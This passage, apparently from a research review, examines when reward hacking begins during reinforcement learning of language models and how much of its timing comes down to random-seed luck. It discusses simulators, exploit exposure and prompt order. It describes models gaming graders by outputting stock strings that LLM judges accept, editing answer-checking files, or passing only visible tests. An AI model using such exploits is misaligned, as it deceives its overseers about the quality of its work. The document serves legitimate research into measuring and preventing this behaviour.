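K should also equal the number of exploits that the starting policy would produce by the noise-free onset, so sampling that policy can test this value. With 256 rollouts per update and an onset at update 100, K = 3 would mean one exploit in about 8,500 rollouts. Deng and colleagues sampled the starting policy 1,024 times on each of 992 problems, enough to find about 120 exploits at that rate. If exploits are ten times as common, K is about 30 and sampling luck explains a spread of only 13 percent. The rest of the spread would need another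 cause, such as a few prompts on which an exploit has an unusually large effect on other prompts.

### A simulator in which only the sampling is random

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator, SimHack, to predict onset without training the model. Instead of the network's weights, it stores each prompt's probabilities of producing a correct solution, a hack or anything else. In each simulated update, it draws rollout outcomes for the recipe's scheduled prompts from a multinomial distribution, which extends repeated coin flips to more than two outcomes. A Wright–Fisher model draws its next generation in the same way.

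The outcomes then change the probabilities. The simulator converts rewards into advantages relative to the other rollouts of the prompt, as GRPO does, and combines them into a signal that acts on every prompt. If D is the amount by which training has shifted a behaviour's logit on some prompt, one update is approximately

D ← D + ρ(A·D + b),

where ρ follows the learning-rate schedule. The sampled batch determines A and b. A amplifies or weakens the shift so far, and b adds a new one. Each combination of prompt and behaviour has one set of fitted numbers for how strongly it influences others and another for how strongly it responds. A successful hack on one problem can thus make hacks likelier on problems that are not in the batch. In biological terms, each prompt is a small population of three types, and events in one population change the odds in the rest.

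The researchers fitted these numbers to ten runs of the smaller model and then simulated each of the larger model's eight recipes 100 times. The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for the estimate from five real runs. The correlation between predicted and actual recipe rankings was 0.85 for the simulator and 0.67 for five real runs. A developer who tests each recipe with five seeds would often rank recipes wrongly.

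The comparison somewhat favours the simulator, because its 100 simulated runs average out most of the luck, while the other estimate comes from comparing two noisy medians. Both methods had zero error on the recipe with the lower learning rate, which lowers both averages. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

Only the multinomial draws are random, so the simulator could show whether sampling noise produces the right amount of variation as well as the right median. The closest test of this uses the time by which a fifth of runs had reached onset. Deng and colleagues scored predictions of that time with a loss that penalises late predictions four times as heavily as early ones. The simulator's average loss was 7.9 percent, barely better than the 8.3 percent for five real runs. In three recipes its loss was between 14 and 16 percent, equivalent to predicting a time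 almost a fifth too late. That could mean that real onsets vary more than simulated ones, or that the simulator predicted all onsets too late in those recipes.

### More rollouts and a lower learning rate

Hacking began earlier when Deng and colleagues increased the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64. They attribute this to discovery, because more rollouts are more likely to include a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. Larger groups also increase the scaled advantage of a lone success and reduce sampling noise, and both effects would make hacking begin earlier too.

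The two-option model suggests that discovery and weaker noise explain the smaller part of the effect. With plain gradient steps and unscaled advantages, doubling the rollouts makes the mean onset earlier by only 2 percent at K = 10 and 20 percent at K = 1. With both Adam and scaled advantages, doubling the rollouts would halve the mean onset time, so hacking would begin after about the same *total* number of rollouts. To separate the explanations, a trainer could stop dividing advantages by the standard deviation, or add prompts instead of rollouts per prompt.

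With Adam and scaled advantages, the relative spread should stay the same as groups grow. The implied spreads are 25 and 45 percent for 16 rollouts, 60 percent for 32 and 35 percent for 64. They don't fall steadily, but ten runs per recipe are too few to rule out a steady decline.

The learning rate had a clear effect. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵, both the predicted and the actual onsets were identical in every split of the ten runs. Deng and colleagues record the last update as the onset of any run that never reaches the threshold, so almost certainly none of the ten runs reached it.

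The model predicts this outcome for many exploits. The larger model's runs lasted about 200 updates under the cosine schedule. If the rate falls to zero, the sum of the learning rates over a whole run at 3 × 10⁻⁵ is the same as over the first 50 updates at 7 × 10⁻⁵. An exploit that takes longer than 50 updates to become dominant at the higher rate should therefore not become dominant at the lower one. The result supports the predicted effect on mean onset but is not evidence about the spread.

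### When the starting frequency predicts onset

In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a policy that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset. This fits the model, where onset depends on the learning rate and the exploit's advantage as well as its starting probability. They also count failed attempts as hacks, which earn less than a correct program, and correct programs with weak tests, which earn the same. A policy can therefore produce many hacks that earn too little reward for training to reinforce them much.

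Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of starting frequency more directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues chose 14 such patterns and fine-tuned the policy to produce them at different rates. Before reinforcement learning, they calculated each pattern's exposure, the expected number of accepted copies in an update of 256 rollouts.

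Their definition of onset is stricter about timing than Deng and colleagues' but requires far less hacking. They tested the policy every ten updates and dated onset to the first of two consecutive tests in which a pattern's share of accepted wrong answers was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value.

In all 12 main runs with an onset, the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. The number of updates before onset was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure (the exponent was −1.03). This relationship is expected under the ordinary softmax gradient, where a rare exploit takes about 1/(αΔx₀) updates to become common. Under the natural gradient, the time would depend on the logarithm of the starting probability. Lyu and colleagues also calculated a time of that kind, but its rank correlation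 with the observed onsets was weaker (0.73, against −0.84 for exposure). The evidence favours the ordinary gradient but does not settle the matter, because it comes from 12 runs with three starting policies.

The fitted relationship implies that onset comes after the starting policy would have produced about 280 accepted exploits. This puts K in the hundreds, so sampling luck should change the onset by only 5 to 7 percent, including the effect of rejected exploits. As a check, Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for six additional runs before training. The runs covered three settings, each with two patterns and two seeds.

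| Competing patterns | Seed | Starting share of first winner | Predicted onset | First onset | Takeover by the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boastful introduction, claim that the answer is correct | 0 | 2.1% | 82 | 60 | none |
| | 1 | 2.2% | 81 | 50 | 70 |
| "{", "Thought process:" | 0 | 2.5% | 62 | 40 | 50 |
| | 1 | 2.6% | 59 | 40 | 170 |
| Claim that the answer is correct, fake system message | 0 | 1.4% | 84 | 60 | none |
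| | 1 | 1.6% | 74 | 50 | none |

The first onsets within each pair differ by at most ten updates, which is the interval between tests. This is consistent with luck having a small effect, though three pairs are very few. All six onsets came earlier than the fitted line predicted, so the line missed something common to both seeds.

Later takeovers were much less predictable. "Thought process:" replaced "{" after 50 updates with one seed and 170 with the other. In the first setting, claiming that the answer is correct was the better exploit, because the judge accepted it 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the boastful introduction. It took over with seed 1 but disappeared from the policy's answers with seed 0, even though it had started out more common there, at 0.59 percent compared with 0.39 percent. This pattern is expected when the first exploit to take over leaves its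 rival with so few samples per update that chance determines whether the rival recovers.

A difference in starting conditions can easily look like luck in these experiments. One judge's flaws led to hacking with only one of three seeds. In the main runs, each seed also assigned different fine-tuning rates to the patterns, and that seed was the only one in which any pattern had an exposure above 1.92, the lowest exposure at which hacking occurred in those runs. The same threshold correctly predicted whether hacking would occur in eight of nine runs with other judges.

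Without the special fine-tuning, the patterns were so rare that their exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted them all. Extending the fitted line to such low exposure puts onset at about 10,000 updates, and Lyu and colleagues saw no onset within 300 updates. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* likewise reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The project used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and its researchers suspect that Qwen3 models do not readily transfer hacking from one problem to another. If so, each exploit would need its own run of successful samples.

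*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting frequency in a different task. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that checks the answer. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent demonstrated hacking. Hacking began later with 5 percent than with 10 or 20. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80 percent of the time in all three cases, so for this model the percentage of hacking examples affected only the timing. Qwen2.5-3B eventually hacked about 19 percent of the time with 5 percent hacking examples, compared with 45 to 52 percent of the time with 10 or 20.

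In a larger experiment, 1.2 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained hacks. Most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters began hacking within 100 updates, but Llama-3.1-8B never did. The starting frequency of hacks therefore predicts onset poorly across models, although raising it in the same model usually makes onset earlier.

Onset time also depends on how often an exploit accompanies good answers. Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge and compared how often the rewarded habit appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 updates. On the same instruction-following data, onset came at update 116 for a preferred word that was slightly more common in good answers, and at update 478 for self-praise, which was much less common in them. A habit that accompanies good answers gains from their rewards before the bias itself has much effect. Across six settings with an onset,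 a weaker association with good answers generally went with a later onset, but each setting had only one run, so luck could account for part of the difference.

### Hard prompts and prompt order

Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of experiments that differed only in the difficulty of the prompts. In seven pairs, hacking emerged on the hard prompts but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. At first, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19 to 23 percent of responses to hard prompts and 61 to 67 percent of responses to easy ones. An exploit accepted half the time would therefore be better than average on hard prompts but worse than average on easy ones, so selection in the model can favour it on the first set and oppose it on the second.

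This makes it less surprising that Deng and colleagues found earlier hacking when training on easy prompts first than with many other orders. They suggest that this schedule concentrates the hard prompts in later batches, where correct solutions are rare and compete only weakly with hacks. Easy-first training also had the smallest implied spread between seeds, about 15 percent. This may be because hacking increased rapidly once the hard prompts appeared, at the same update in every run, but this can't be confirmed from the aggregate errors.

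The researchers then used the simulator to select four hand-designed prompt orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average with these orders than with four standard orders of the same problems. This delay was larger than the typical difference in onset between two seeds of one recipe. The accuracy of honest solutions before onset was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

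### Runs with the same settings and different endings

The ten unpenalised runs by Jiang and colleagues give final states but no onset times. Seven hacked and two collapsed. The model wrote short Python programs and was rewarded for passing the one test shown in the prompt. The other tests were hidden. After 120 updates, the hacking runs passed the visible test on 90 to 100 percent of 60 evaluation problems but passed all the tests on only one problem.

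The remaining run counted as honest because its visible and hidden test results differed little. But it passed the visible test on only five problems and the full set of tests on none, so it had hardly learned to write working programs. It might have hacked or collapsed if training had continued.

The collapses may have arisen from a small penalty for longer code. If all eight rollouts of a problem fail the visible test, they still receive slightly different rewards because of their lengths. GRPO magnifies these differences when it divides by the standard deviation, which pushes the policy towards shorter answers. A run that happened to find few passing programs early on could then have shortened its answers until they no longer contained a program. If so, hacking and collapse would both have resulted from the same early luck, but the final states are not enough to test this.

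Seven of the ten runs hacked, which is compatible with a true hacking probability anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. The runs show that the outcome can depend on the seed, but ten are too few to estimate the probability precisely.

Jiang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for suspected cheating, using only eight rollouts of one problem per update. In one condition, a cheat earned more reward than a failure but less than an honest pass. Late in training, cheats made up 51 percent of passing solutions on average across six seeds. The confidence interval of 18 to 84 percent implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 41 points. The largest possible standard deviation is 50 points, which would occur if half the runs cheated on every pass and the other half on none. Most seeds must therefore have been close to one extreme.

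A small batch does not always produce such differences. The five runs in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* all ended in hacking. They used only two prompts with eight rollouts each, but exploits were so common at the start that even a batch of 16 almost always contained several.

Seeds can also change the timing more than the result. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of automated testing for an ice-hockey video game, trained an agent 20 times to find easy ways to score. Every run settled on one of two exploits, a snapshot from the left or a backhand shot from the right, but the time to converge ranged from 16 to 152 minutes. Each seed also gave the agent's neural networks different starting weights, so sampling luck is only one possible cause of this range.

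### What distorts the measurements

Runs that never reach onset cause the most serious problem. Recording the final update as their onset time makes the spread look smaller than it is. Suppose the true onsets are normally distributed with a mean of 164 updates and a standard deviation of 37. Stopping training at update 200 would reduce the recorded standard deviation to 32, and stopping at update 164 would reduce it to 22. A change in batch size or learning rate that delays onset could therefore seem to make it more predictable. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, avoids this by recording only that onset had not happened by the last update. Lyu and colleagues used a method of this kind for part of their analysis.

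The spread is also uncertain with so few seeds. With ten normally distributed onsets, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. Most of the differences in spread between recipes in the table at the start of this section fall within that range.

Runs with the same seed can still differ. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small reward-hacking study with mostly one seed per condition, notes that the software libraries PyTorch and Stable-Baselines3 can produce different results from identical seeds. In a language model, a tiny numerical difference can change one sampled token and then the rest of the response. The next update then differs too, and the two runs are soon sampling unrelated batches. Repeated runs with one seed should therefore vary almost as much as runs with different seeds. This extra variation is still sampling luck, so it is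 mainly a problem for experimenters who assume that two runs with the same seed are identical until a setting changes.

A model's previous training can also affect the results. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used models from late 2024 because earlier reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could hide or alter how hacking develops. Deng and colleagues used the newer Qwen3 models. Earlier reinforcement learning of this kind would not explain differences between seeds that share a starting model, but it could change how common the exploit is at the start and how quickly it spreads.

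### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies batch size and learning rate independently with enough seeds to measure the spread in each condition. A grid of three batch sizes and three learning rates, with enough seeds in each cell, would do this. The next table gives the model's predictions for that grid under Adam, when additional rollouts come from additional prompts and K is large. The first number in each cell is the mean onset in updates and the second is the relative spread, both as multiples of their values in the middle cell.

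| Batch size | Half the learning rate | Default learning rate | Double the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4; 1 | 2; 1.41 | 1; 2 |
| 256 | 2; 0.71 | 1; 1 | 0.5; 1.41 |
| 1,024 | 1; 0.5 | 0.5; 0.71 | 0.25; 1 |

The strictest test is the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, where all three cells have the same learning rate divided by the square root of batch size. Onset in these cells should come after the same total number of rollouts, with the same relative spread. The spread should differ fourfold between the other two corners. If the relative spread were the same in all nine cells, sampling noise could not be its main source.

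About 18 seeds per cell would usually be enough to detect a twofold difference in spread, so 20 would be a reasonable number. A small model would keep the compute manageable. Deng and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-0.6B needed about 0.056 GPU-hours per update of roughly 256 rollouts. If the mean onset in the middle cell is 100 updates, and every run lasts three times its cell's mean onset, the whole grid would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what Deng and colleagues used.

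The experimenters should keep the learning rate constant after warm-up, in addition to fixing the prompt order and initial weights and counting exploits to estimate K, as described earlier. The exploit should be common enough to reach onset in nearly every run, but rare enough that chance still affects when onset occurs.

An experiment that takes less compute could show when the random variation in onset time arises. Researchers would save a run before it had sampled any exploits and again after the exploit's probability had grown tenfold, then continue each saved copy 20 times with fresh random samples. In the model, only about 1 percent of the variance in onset time arises after the tenfold increase, so onset times from the later copy should have about a tenth of the standard deviation of those from the earlier one.
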